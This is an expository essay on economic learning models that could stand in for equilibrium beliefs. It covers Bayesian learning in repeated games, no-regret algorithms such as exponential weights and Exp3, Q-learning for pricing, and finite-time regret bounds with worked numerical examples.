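# Learning algorithms in place of equilibrium beliefs in economic models, and their finite-time guarantees

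## Equilibrium beliefs and the reasons to replace them

Most economic models need an assumption about what people expect. A shopkeeper who sets a price has to guess what the shop across the road will charge, and a family that takes out a mortgage has to guess where interest rates will go. The standard assumption is that people revise their beliefs by the laws of probability and already know how everyone else behaves in equilibrium. Learning models replace this knowledge of the equilibrium with a learning rule, a procedure that turns a player's past observations into its next action. The player, which may be a person, firm or computer program, starts without this knowledge and improves with data, so it matters how much it improves and how soon. A finite-time guarantee bounds the distance from some target after a stated number of rounds, rather than in the limit.

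### Games, priors and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. A strategy is a player's complete plan, which may include choosing at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half, since an opponent could exploit any other probability. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than epsilon by changing only their own strategy. Results about learning usually concern epsilon-Nash equilibria, because a learner rarely reaches an equilibrium exactly.

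Many games involve private information, such as a firm's own costs. A player's prior is what it believes about the hidden facts before seeing any evidence, and Bayes' rule is the formula for revising that belief. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a rival is equally likely to have low or high costs, and would cut its price with probability 0.8 if its costs were low and 0.2 if they were high. The total probability of a price cut is 0.5, of which low-cost rivals account for 0.4, so after seeing a cut the shopkeeper believes the rival has low costs with probability 0.8. This calculation is easy once the shopkeeper has the two probabilities of a price cut, but those describe the rival's strategy and are hard to find. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information, in which beliefs come from a prior shared by all players. It assumes that the shopkeeper already knows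 the rival's strategy.

Macroeconomists use a related idea for markets in which no single participant matters. In a rational expectations equilibrium, people's forecasts match the true distribution of the outcomes that those forecasts help to cause. John Muth proposed it in 1961, and Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, goes back to his example of firms that must decide on production one period before they sell. Measure the price p as a deviation from its long-run average. Buyers demand -beta p. Firms supply gamma p^e + u, where p^e is the price they expected and u is a random shock. Setting demand equal to supply gives

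p = -(gamma/beta) p^e - u/beta.

When firms expect a high price, they supply more, which pushes the actual price down. If gamma/beta is 0.5, the shock averages zero and firms expect a price 10 above normal, the actual price will average 5 below normal. Firms are right on average only if they expect the normal price, so that is the rational expectation. Rational expectations appeal to modellers because the theory determines what people expect, so nobody has to measure it. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, who brought rational expectations into modern macroeconomics in 1971, complained that under the fixed forecasting rules of the time, people made persistent, costly errors that were easy to correct.

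The speed of learning is how fast an error shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. An error that falls like T^(-1/2) halves when T quadruples, and one that falls like T^(-1) halves when T doubles. These rates leave out the constant in front, which can matter a good deal. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, bounds the average payoff per round that one standard learning rule loses compared with the best single fixed action in hindsight. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 times the square root of (ln k)/T. For ten actions, that is about 0.30 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. A program that bids in online advertising auctions may play 10,000 rounds in an afternoon, but a shop that sets one price a day would need 27 years.

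### What a bid of 0.30 reveals

A sealed-bid auction illustrates the role of equilibrium knowledge. Two bidders compete for one object, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder's value for the object is private and drawn independently from a uniform distribution on 0 to 1.

If the rival always bids half its value, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b (up to 0.5) wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v who bids b expects to gain 2b(v - b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

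Now suppose the bidder learns that the rival bid 0.30. In equilibrium the rival's value must be 0.60, but a bidder who does not already know the rival's strategy cannot infer this. The rival's value would be 0.30 if it bid its full value, and about 0.55 if it bid the square of its value. The rival's strategy also affects how much the bidder should bid. Against a rival who bids the square of its value, a bid of b wins with probability equal to the square root of b, and the best bid is a third of one's value instead of half.

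To work out the rival's strategy, the bidder would have to know what is best for the rival. That depends on what the rival expects the bidder to do, which depends on the bidder's own strategy. Equilibrium theory avoids this circularity by assuming that both bidders are at the one point where all of these guesses are correct. It does not explain how two bidders who start elsewhere would get there.

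### Why economists want something else

The shared prior is probably the hardest assumption to believe. Both bidders must know that values are uniform on 0 to 1, know that the other knows it, and so on. Real bidders have at best a record of past sales. Surveys find that households disagree widely about the economy's future. Moll contrasts this disagreement with the "communism" of rational expectations, the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent's term for the assumption that everyone holds the same beliefs. The econometrician Charles Manski objects that a person trying to learn a true probability distribution faces the same problems of inference as an economist, and economists seldom learn such distributions completely.

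Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Hartline treats equilibrium play as an algorithm in which a player updates on their own signal, calculates everyone else's equilibrium strategy, and then best responds. The second step is the difficulty because, under standard assumptions, no procedure finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Hartline argues that if algorithms cannot do this, neither can people, alone or in groups. This worst-case argument undercuts equilibrium as a general account of how players choose, though many particular games, including the auction above, are easy to solve.

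Many players are now algorithms. Sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use software to set prices and bids, and some of these marketplaces supply the software themselves. Such a program may use only a log of past actions and payoffs. In these cases a learning rule describes what the player does, and is hardly a simplifying assumption about psychology.

Moll's own case against equilibrium beliefs comes from macroeconomic models in which households differ in income and wealth. Households in these models care only about their own circumstances and the wages and interest rates they face. But rich and poor households save and work differently, so wages and interest rates depend on the distribution of income and wealth. A household with rational expectations therefore has to forecast the whole distribution in order to forecast two prices. If a computer sorts households into, say, 100,000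 combinations of income and wealth, the distribution is a list of 100,000 numbers, and predicting the next list takes a table of 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns that summarises how other households move between those combinations. Under rational expectations, tracking prices alone is not enough, because two different distributions can produce the same prices today and different ones tomorrow. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the Master equation, nicknamed the "Monster equation". Moll argues that it is implausible that real households solve this equation when it is hard to solve even with the best numerical methods.

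A well-known shortcut, due to Per Krusell and Anthony Smith and also to Wouter Den Haan, lets households forecast a few summary figures, such as average wealth. Moll finds this hardly more lifelike, and knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts mean wealth in order to forecast interest rates. He would have households forecast prices directly, using some subjective belief. Once the modeller has specified the belief, finding the prices that clear the markets is not hard. The difficulty is that there are endlessly many beliefs to choose from, and he proposes three criteria to narrow the field:

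- The replacement must be computationally tractable. This rules out several popular theories of biased expectations, which start from the rational forecast and distort it, since people would need the rational forecast first.
- It must be consistent with the evidence on how people form expectations, much of which comes from surveys.
- Beliefs must respond to the world of the model. In a stable environment with a long record of prices they should come close to how prices actually behave, and in any environment they should shift when policy shifts. Otherwise the model falls to Lucas's critique of 1976: people change their expectations when the government changes its policy, so a model that holds expectations fixed will mispredict the policy's effects.

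Moll does not claim to have a replacement for equilibrium beliefs. His criteria also do not specify how long a "sufficiently long" record of prices is or how close the beliefs must come. A finite-time guarantee would specify both.

Defenders of equilibrium usually reply that the theory doesn't assume people solve these equations, only that they behave as if they had. Herbert Simon's distinction from the 1970s between substantive and procedural rationality helps in judging this reply. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is the right choice given a person's goals and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from sensible deliberation, given what the person knows and can compute. The as-if defence is only about substantive rationality, but people still need some procedure to reach the right choice, and the defence is weaker the slower that procedure is. If a simple rule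 gets a bidder near the equilibrium bid within fifty auctions, equilibrium is a decent approximation for experienced bidders, but if the rule takes fifty thousand, the as-if assumption is wrong for nearly everyone.

Sargent took up the procedural side in his 1993 book *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*. QuantEcon's online lecture *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* reviews the programme. Sargent wanted to replace the rational agents in the models with "artificially intelligent" ones who behave like econometricians: they gather data, form theories, estimate and adapt. He hoped this would produce a theory of transitions, such as the transition that Eastern European reformers had to manage without guidance after 1989.

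He judged the results to be mixed. Learning helped to compute equilibria and to select among them when a model had several, but it did not produce the theory of transitions, and results on the speed of convergence were scarce. The QuantEcon lecture simulates one market in which traders forecast by averaging past prices with a starting guess that has the weight of fifty observations. Their forecasts converge to the rational expectation, but about half of the initial error remains after 400 periods.

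Modellers also had to decide in advance what the agents knew, what they conditioned on and what kind of rule they could learn, and outcomes were sensitive to those decisions. One simulated economy of patient traders has a single stationary equilibrium in theory, but the artificial agents settled on a pattern of trade that is not an equilibrium, because the learning algorithm had in effect made them impatient. A different algorithm reached the equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs. Equilibrium beliefs are implausible, but they leave the modeller nothing to tune, so anyone who gives them up takes on this problem.

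### Keeping Bayes' rule and dropping equilibrium

One compromise is to keep Bayes' rule and drop only the assumption that beliefs are correct from the start. Economists call this kind of learning rational, because anyone who maximises expected utility must update by Bayes' rule, and they tend to dismiss other kinds as ad hoc (Blume and Easley, 1993, *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*). But Bayes' rule alone restricts behaviour very little. Blume and Easley prove that, when players consider only the current round, practically any pattern of play is consistent with Bayesian players who hold suitably chosen beliefs, as long as the players choose independently and avoid dominated strategies (those that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do).

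Updating beliefs need not even improve forecasts. Suppose a player believes that its opponent fixed a list of heads and tails in advance, and the player considers every list equally likely. Each round rules out half of the remaining lists, but the player's forecast for the next round is always 50:50.

A condition on the beliefs must be added. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds a belief about the others' strategies and maximises its expected payoff given that belief. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually chose, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate predictions, and play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each belief need only contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it puts positive probability,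 however small, on the opponents' actual strategies. The players need no shared prior, and their initial beliefs can be very inaccurate.

Suppose a player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it puts some positive weight w on the truth. A Bayesian forecast averages over all the strategies that the player considers possible, so it gives any sequence of play at least w times its true probability. The player's total forecasting error over all rounds, in the Kullback-Leibler measure (the average log of the true probability divided by the forecast one), therefore never exceeds ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this total is below 14, and after T rounds the root-mean-square gap between forecast and true probabilities is at most about 2.6 times T^(-1/2). That rate is respectable, so the obstacle is the size of the weight. A player who spreads its belief evenly over all lists of T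 heads and tails gives the true list a weight of only 2^(-T). The bound on the total error is then T ln 2, which grows in proportion to the length of the game and so does not guarantee that the forecasts improve.

A player's belief must cover few enough strategies to give the opponent's actual strategy some weight, and enough strategies to include it. John Nachbar objects that optimising players tend to choose strategies outside any set that meets both requirements. His *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many repeated games, if beliefs are even-handed in a sense he calls neutral, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain would not occur.

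Nachbar (1996), a working-paper version, gives an example in matching pennies. Each player thinks that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin each round. The best reply is to watch the first round and then settle on one action. The player who wants to match copies what it saw, the player who wants to differ plays the opposite, and each repeats its choice forever. Neither player thought the other might use this strategy. From the second round on, one of them loses every round. The loser has seen its opponent play different sides in the first two rounds, so it concludes that it faces a fair coin and sees no reason to change.

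Adding more strategies to the set does not help. For any strategy that never randomises, some opposing strategy beats it in every round. If the player's belief let the player learn to recognise that opponent, the player would abandon the strategy on meeting the opponent, so the strategy could not have been the best reply to the belief. Nachbar explains that a richer set of possible opponents makes the best reply more complicated, so it again falls outside the set. If the belief covers every possible strategy, the best reply is included, but the player can no longer learn to predict the opponent. The result holds for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are, and for most other games if the players are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised it. The result is an obstacle to a theory of learning, but Nachbar claims only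 that failure cannot be ruled out.

Bayesian learning is still possible in many coordination games, where both sides gain by acting together. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every conceivable path. In a coordination game, an opponent who thwarts the other player in every round also hurts itself, so an optimising player will never do this. The argument does not help with matching pennies when players are impatient, because there an opponent who thwarts the other player wins.

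The conflict between prediction and exact optimisation remains even if players also give up Bayes' rule, as Foster and Young (2012) show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. They vary matching pennies so that the prizes are ice cream, crisps and the like, and neither player knows how much the other enjoys them. Equilibrium requires both players to randomise, but a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails. If the history so far leads player B to forecast heads with probability 0.127, B randomises only if B's tastes make the two sides equally attractive at exactly that forecast. Only finitely many forecasts are possible at any date, while tastes vary over a continuum, so the probability of exact indifference is zero. B therefore plays one side for certain. An opponent who predicts well would foresee this and respond,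 which would make B's own forecast wrong. Foster and Young prove that in such games, with probability one, some player never learns to predict, whatever learning rule the players use and however far ahead they look.

That result assumes that the players are exactly rational, and it concerns what they can predict. The frequencies of their actions may follow a very different pattern. In fictitious play, an old learning rule, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In matching pennies, those frequencies approach the equilibrium's 50:50 even though neither player ever randomizes.

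In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine avoided the problem in another way, by replacing the fixed pair of opponents with large populations. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, November 2026) sets out the model and strengthens its main result. Each period, an agent meets random opponents, sees only the outcome of its own match and updates its belief. When an agent leaves, a newcomer takes its place. In a steady state, the mix of experiences in the population stays constant, so an agent can treat its opponents' behaviour as a fixed unknown. It also need not consider how its moves today will change the next stranger's play, an effect that caused the trouble in repeated matching pennies.

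Learners may experiment too little to reach equilibrium. In an example from Fudenberg and He, commuters choose each day between a road that always has a delay of one half and another road, A, where the chance of a delay of 1 equals the share of commuters using it. Newcomers expect that chance to be three quarters. If they discount the future heavily enough, nobody ever tries road A, even though it is empty and has no delay. Patient commuters do try it, and as patience grows, the share using road A approaches the equilibrium share of one half. Fudenberg and Levine had shown that steady states approach Nash equilibrium as agents become patient and long-lived, provided that lifetimes grow suitably faster than patience. Fudenberg and He remove this condition on how fast lifetimes must grow.

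Beliefs must still satisfy a condition, but it is milder than requiring a grain of truth about one opponent's exact strategy. The prior's density has to stay within fixed multiples of a standard family of distributions. A prior that merely rules nothing out is not enough, because in one three-player game such a prior supports, at every level of patience, an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

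This is perhaps the best case anyone has made for Bayesian learners, but it still falls short of what a modeller of real bidders or firms needs. The newcomers' belief that behaviour is constant is correct only because the population has already settled, so the theory describes the steady state but not how the population reaches it. The main theorems give limits as patience and lifetimes grow, but no numerical result for an agent of a given age. Every agent must also solve a lifelong problem of optimal experimentation, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary person such as a commuter.

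### What a learning rule has to supply

A bidder in the auction could use a much simpler rule. Suppose it has seen five past bids by rivals: 0.10, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.48. Its own value today is 0.80. For any bid, it can multiply the fraction of the five it would have beaten by the profit from winning. A bid just over 0.41 beats four of them and would have earned about 0.312 on average, while a bid just over 0.48 beats all five and would have earned about 0.32. So it bids just over 0.48, without having to infer the rivals' values from their bids.

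A usable learning rule must rely only on information the player has and steps the player can carry out. Here the information is the player's own value and a list of past bids. If the auctioneer tells the losers only that they lost, the rule must work without that list. Players can count and compare, but they often cannot solve for a rival's equilibrium strategy.

The rule also needs a bound on how much the player can still be losing after T rounds, and that bound is useful only for the opponents and environments it covers. If rivals bid half of a uniform value, the bid of 0.48 earns 0.307 on average, against 0.32 for the ideal bid of 0.40, so the loss after five observations is about 0.013. But this result comes from one favorable sample and one predictable rival. Picking whatever would have done best so far can also do badly. Hartline gives a sequence of payoffs, in a choice between two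 actions, on which this rule loses about half of the maximum payoff per round for as long as the sequence lasts.

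## Choosing a learning rule to fit what a player observes

The bidder who settled on 0.48, because that bid would have earned the most against five past bids, was following the leader: playing whatever has done best so far. To judge such a rule, a modeller needs a yardstick that works without a prior or an equilibrium. The usual choice is regret, the average payoff per round that a player lost by not playing the best single fixed action in hindsight. If u(a, t) is what action a would have paid in round t, and a_t is the action the player chose, then after T rounds

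Regret = (1/T) [ max over a of Σ u(a, t) - Σ u(a_t, t) ],

where both sums run over the T rounds. A no-regret rule is a learning rule whose regret goes to zero as rounds accumulate, whatever the other players do.

The benchmark is a single fixed action, so a player can have no regret and still miss a pattern that an attentive person would spot. Swap regret, a stricter measure, looks for a better substitute for each action separately. The fixed-action benchmark also takes the other players' moves as given. It therefore ignores how a rival would have reacted to a different price, but the player needs no theory of its rivals.

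### Why following the leader fails

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the player starts with A. In round 1, A pays 0 and B pays 0.5, so the player switches to B. In round 2, A pays 1 and B pays 0. A now leads by 1 to 0.5, so the player switches back to A, but in round 3 A pays 0 and B pays 1. If the payoffs keep alternating like this, the player earns nothing, while either action on its own would have earned about half a point per round, so average regret approaches 1/2. In matching pennies, an opponent who has worked out the rule will produce this kind of sequence.

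An opponent who knows a deterministic rule can beat it in every round, which is the weakness that Nachbar exploited. The opponent gives the player's next action 0 points and every other action 1. Over T rounds the k actions then offer (k - 1)T points in total, so at least one action offers at least (1 - 1/k)T, while the player gets none. Regret per round is therefore at least 1/2 with two actions and at least 0.9 with ten, so a no-regret rule has to randomise. *Conditional Universal Consistency* uses the same argument to rule out classical fictitious play, which for a single player is the same as following the leader.

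Following the leader is still optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as Hartline points out. Fudenberg and Levine's *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* shows that fictitious play also does well against arbitrary opponents as long as it switches actions infrequently. It does badly when small changes in the totals keep changing which action leads, and an opponent who is also learning can easily cause that.

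### Exponential weights

The standard repair is to favour the leader without committing to it. Exponential weights does this with one parameter, the learning rate eta:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After seeing what every action would have paid, multiply each action's weight by (1 + eta) raised to the power of its payoff.

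With eta = 1, an action's weight doubles when its payoff is 1 and stays the same when its payoff is 0. The first four rounds on the sequence that makes follow-the-leader fail are as follows.

| Round | Payoffs (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Probabilities (A, B) | Expected payoff | Follow the leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.41 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
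| 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 1.41 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 2, 2.83 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |

The player favors the wrong action every time, but only slightly, and its regret settles near 0.09 instead of 0.5. At a slower rate, eta = 0.1, the player favors the wrong action less, its expected payoff is 0.488 per round, and its regret settles near 0.01. The slower rate does worse when the environment is simple. If A always pays 1 and B always pays 0, a player with eta = 1 loses about 1.3 points in total before it almost stops choosing B, while a player with eta = 0.1 loses about 7.5.

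A modeller can use exponential weights to describe people as well as software. The rule is equivalent to adding a new random bonus to each action's total past payoff every round and choosing the action with the highest sum, if the bonuses are drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Economists use the same random bonuses in models of choice to represent tastes that vary for reasons the observer can't see. Fudenberg and Levine arrived at the exponential formula from game theory and called it cautious fictitious play. *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, 2026) treats a family of such rules as best responses to past play with a penalty for over-commitment.

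The proof that regret vanishes tracks the total weight. It starts at k. In a round where the player's expected payoff is g, the total weight grows by a factor of at most 1 + eta g, which is at most e^(eta g). After T rounds the total is therefore at most k e^(eta G), where G is the player's expected payoff over all rounds. The total is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, which is (1 + eta)^B if that action has earned B. Taking logarithms,

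B ln(1 + eta) ≤ ln k + eta G.

Since ln(1 + eta) is at least eta - eta², and B is at most T, this rearranges to

B - G ≤ eta T + (ln k)/eta.

The term eta T accounts for regret from reacting to noise, and (ln k)/eta accounts for regret from starting out ignorant. Setting eta to sqrt((ln k)/T) makes the two terms equal, and dividing their sum by T gives Hartline's bound on regret per round, 2 sqrt((ln k)/T). The only restriction on the payoffs is that they lie between 0 and 1. An opponent may choose them after studying all of the player's past moves, provided the player makes a fresh random draw of its action in each round.

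This choice of eta requires knowing T, and few real players know how long a game will last. One solution is to shrink the learning rate over time. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) uses a rate proportional to sqrt((ln k)/t) in round t, which keeps regret to at most 4 sqrt((ln k)/T) for every T. This doubles the constant, so the same guarantee takes four times as many rounds.

No rule can improve much on this. Suppose every payoff is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Any rule then earns 1/2 per round on average, but the luckiest of the k actions will have earned more by chance. When k and T are large, its lead is about sqrt((ln k)/(2T)) per round, so any rule must have at least that much regret on some sequence. Some algorithms match this figure when they know T, and *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) confirms the constant with a lower bound that holds at finite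 T.

With ten actions, the bound 2 sqrt((ln k)/T) guarantees regret of at most 0.05 after about 3,700 rounds. The best-tuned algorithms need only about 460, and by the coin-toss argument no rule can guarantee 0.05 in fewer than about 240. A modeller who uses the textbook bound to predict how long learning takes will therefore overstate the time by a factor of eight or more.

### Seeing only one's own payoff

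Exponential weights needs full feedback, where the player sees the payoff every action would have given after each round. A shop that charges 9 dollars learns how many customers bought at that price, but not how many would have bought at 8 or 10 dollars. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees only the payout of the chosen machine.

The player can fill in the missing payoffs with estimates. Suppose it chooses an action with probability 0.1 and the action pays 0.6. It records 0.6/0.1 = 6 in the rounds when it plays the action and 0 in all the others. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely it plays the action, so the average record is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, the true payoff.

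In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) combined these estimates with exponential weights in an algorithm called Exp3. With a small probability g, the player picks one of the k actions uniformly at random; otherwise it draws from the weights as before. It then updates only the weight of the action it played, using the inflated payoff.

Forced exploration limits how large the payoff estimates can get. If the probability of an action fell to one in a million, a single lucky draw would be recorded as a payoff of several hundred thousand and outweigh everything else. With exploration, every action has a probability of at least g/k, so no estimate exceeds k/g. Auer and colleagues give another reason to explore, which is that an action may yield low payoffs at first and high ones later, and a player who has stopped trying it will never find out.

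With a suitable g, regret under Exp3 is at most 2.63 sqrt((k ln k)/T). For ten actions, lowering this bound to 0.05 takes about 64,000 rounds, and the player explores at random in about 1.4 percent of them. Most of the difference from full feedback comes from the extra factor k under the square root, which arises because each round reveals one payoff instead of ten.

| What the player sees | Does it know T? | Bound on regret | Rounds for 0.05 with ten actions |
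|---|---|---|---|
| Every action's payoff | Yes | 2 sqrt((ln k)/T) | 3,700 |
| Every action's payoff | No | 4 sqrt((ln k)/T) | 14,700 |
| Its own payoff | Yes | 2.63 sqrt((k ln k)/T) | 64,000 |
| Its own payoff | No | about 10.5 sqrt((k ln k)/T) | 1 million |

The last row is for a version of Exp3 that starts with an estimate of how much the best action will earn and restarts with an estimate four times as large whenever the old one proves too low. A shop that sets one price a day would need ten years to reach the number of rounds in the first row and 175 years to reach the number in the third.

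These counts depend partly on the method of proof. Hartline analyses a close relative of Exp3 by a simpler route and gets a bound of 3 times the cube root of (k ln k)/T, which would put the wait at about 5 million rounds. The dependence on the number of actions is more fundamental, since Auer and colleagues prove that every bandit rule has regret of order sqrt(k/T) in some environment. Later work removed the logarithm from the upper bound. Refining a price grid from ten prices to a hundred doubles the number of rounds the full-feedback bound takes to reach a given level, and multiplies the number for the Exp3 bound by twenty. Modellers often choose the fineness of the grid arbitrarily, but here it largely determines how fast the model's firms can learn.

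The Exp3 bound covers only expected regret, averaged over the player's own random draws, so it may not be enough for a firm that will run its pricing software once. Auer and colleagues warn that the algorithm's estimates vary so much that regret in a single run might fall only like T^(-1/4). Their variant, Exp3.P, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried and keeps regret near the T^(-1/2) rate with high probability.

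### When today's action changes tomorrow's situation

Regret compares payoffs round by round, which makes sense only if today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's choices. But a shop that clears its shelves with a discount has less to sell next week. In such problems the learner has to value an action partly by the situation, or state, it leads to.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives a payoff u and finds itself in state s'. It then revises one entry in its table:

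Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + eta [ u + delta max over b of Q(s', b) - Q(s, a) ].

Delta is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If the old estimate is 4, the payoff is 0.6, delta is 0.9 and the best entry for the new state is 5, the new estimate is 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1. With eta = 0.1, the entry moves from 4 to 4.11. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest entry and occasionally experiments.

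*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares Q-learning with dynamic programming, the method economists normally use for sequential decision problems. Dynamic programming requires the payoff function and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and it converges at a geometric rate. Q-learning needs only a record of states, actions and payoffs, but converges more slowly. In Rawat's simulations, dynamic programming generally matches or beats Q-learning wherever exact dynamic programming is feasible.

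*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, stores a separate entry for each state-action pair, and lowers eta at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a stationary environment, in which the probabilities of each payoff and each next state depend only on the current state and action and never change.

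Another learner breaks that assumption. If a rival shop is also adjusting its prices, the payoff from charging 9 dollars this month differs from last month's, and the old entries reflect how the rival used to price. The environment is stationary only if the other players' behaviour is, a condition that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) calls false by construction when everyone learns at once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that even if a player stops changing its own strategy, its expected return drifts as the others update theirs.

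*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that when each player runs Q-learning on its own data alone, researchers have proved convergence to Nash equilibrium only for two-player games of pure conflict and two-player games of shared interest. Other versions converge in more games but require more of each player. Nash-Q, for example, requires each player to see the others' rewards, so a shop could not run it on its own sales data alone.

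Choosing eta is also harder when other players are learning. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), drivers on a small road network all learn at once, so travel times are both noisy and shifting. A low eta reduces the effect of noise by averaging each entry over many trips, but it also gives more weight to old trips, when travel times may have been different.

Q-learning does not have vanishing regret either. With a single state and delta = 0, the table is a moving average of each action's past payoffs, so the learner uses a form of follow-the-leader. If it has two actions and experiments in 10 percent of rounds, an opponent who can predict its favoured action can keep its average regret at 0.45 or more. Economists still widely use Q-learning to model pricing software, partly because real programs may well resemble it.

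### Rules that go by the average

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "mean-based" for a property that exponential weights shares with many other learning rules. A mean-based rule almost never plays an action whose past average payoff is clearly below the best action's. More exactly, over T rounds, whenever an action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than gamma T, the rule plays the trailing action with probability at most gamma, where gamma goes to zero as T grows.

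Exponential weights is mean-based because an action's probability can't exceed the ratio of its weight to any other action's weight, and that ratio is (1 + eta)^(-D) when the action trails the other by D points. In the example with ten actions and 3,700 rounds, eta is 0.025. An action that trails by 0.05 per round, or about 184 points in all, is therefore played with probability at most about 1 percent, and one that trails by twice as much with probability at most about 1 in 9,000. Braverman and colleagues show that gamma can shrink roughly like (ln T)/sqrt(T), and that Exp3 is also mean-based.

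Mean-based rules adapt slowly when payoffs change. Suppose action A pays 1 and B pays 0 for 1,000 rounds, and the payoffs then swap for another 1,000. A's total stays ahead until the end, so the player sticks with A through most of the second half and finishes with a little over 1,000 points out of a possible 2,000. The player's regret is still about zero, because always playing A or always playing B would also have earned 1,000. A seller who plans ahead can exploit this delay.

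### No-regret rules against Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works like exponential weights, with models in place of actions. Each observation multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model assigned to it, so the logarithm of that probability acts as the payoff. But the Bayesian's learning rate never falls, however long the game, which is right if one of the models is true and risky otherwise.

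Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, put the two kinds of learner into one model of an asset market. In each period one of several states occurs, say a boom or a slump, with fixed probabilities. Investors divide their wealth among assets that each pay out in one state, and the price of an asset is the total amount invested in it. The payoff is the growth in the logarithm of wealth, so the best fixed policy on average is to split one's wealth in proportion to the true probabilities. For any two investors, n and m, at every date,

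ln(wealth of n / wealth of m) = (total regret of m) - (total regret of n) + a constant,

where total regret is T times the average and the constant reflects their starting wealth. An investor survives only if its total regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's.

This is a much stricter test than vanishing average regret. A Bayesian whose finite list of models contains the truth passes it, for the same reason that a grain of truth makes forecasts accurate. If its prior gives the true model a weight of 1/4, it always has at least a quarter of the wealth that model would have earned. Good no-regret rules for this market have a total regret that grows like ln T, and although that averages only (ln T)/T per round, this Bayesian still drives them out. Even a Bayesian who spreads its prior over all possible probabilities, instead of a short list, falls behind. With two states its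 total regret grows like half of ln T, so, constants aside, after 10,000 periods it has about 1 percent of the wealth of a rival who knew the probabilities from the start.

The result reverses if the Bayesian's list leaves out the true model. Its beliefs converge to the closest model on the list, it keeps making the same small error, and its total regret grows in proportion to T. Any no-regret learner eventually takes nearly all the wealth. In one simulation, the true chance of a boom was 0.7 and the closest of the Bayesian's models put it at 0.8. Over a million periods the no-regret learner ended up with almost everything, although in the first 10,000 the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time. The simulation somewhat favored the no-regret learner, because only it had 0.7 among its options, but the theorem does not depend on this advantage.

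The time a no-regret learner takes to overtake a Bayesian with a wrong model depends on the size of the model's error. Easley and colleagues estimate when the Bayesian's expected share drops below half, assuming that the probabilities in its best model are off by epsilon and that its rival's total regret over T periods is sqrt(T). Ignoring a constant, their equation gives 1/(4 epsilon^4) periods, which is 2,500 for an error of 0.1 and 25 million for an error of 0.01. A slightly wrong Bayesian can therefore stay ahead of a slow no-regret learner for longer than most markets last.

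Mistakes in updating also break the guarantee. Suppose the Bayesian has the true model on its list but gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight relative to its prior, with errors that average zero. Easley and colleagues prove that its beliefs never settle and its total regret grows in proportion to T, so any learner that converges to the truth drives it out. The errors multiply, so they do not cancel. Overweighting the past by 1 percent and then underweighting it by 1 percent leaves it with slightly less weight than before, and old evidence gradually fades. This theorem may matter less in practice than it appears to. With errors of 1 percent, evidence takes around 20,000 periods to fade, leaving plenty of data to tell 0.7 from 0.8, and the theorem does not give the size of the resulting loss.

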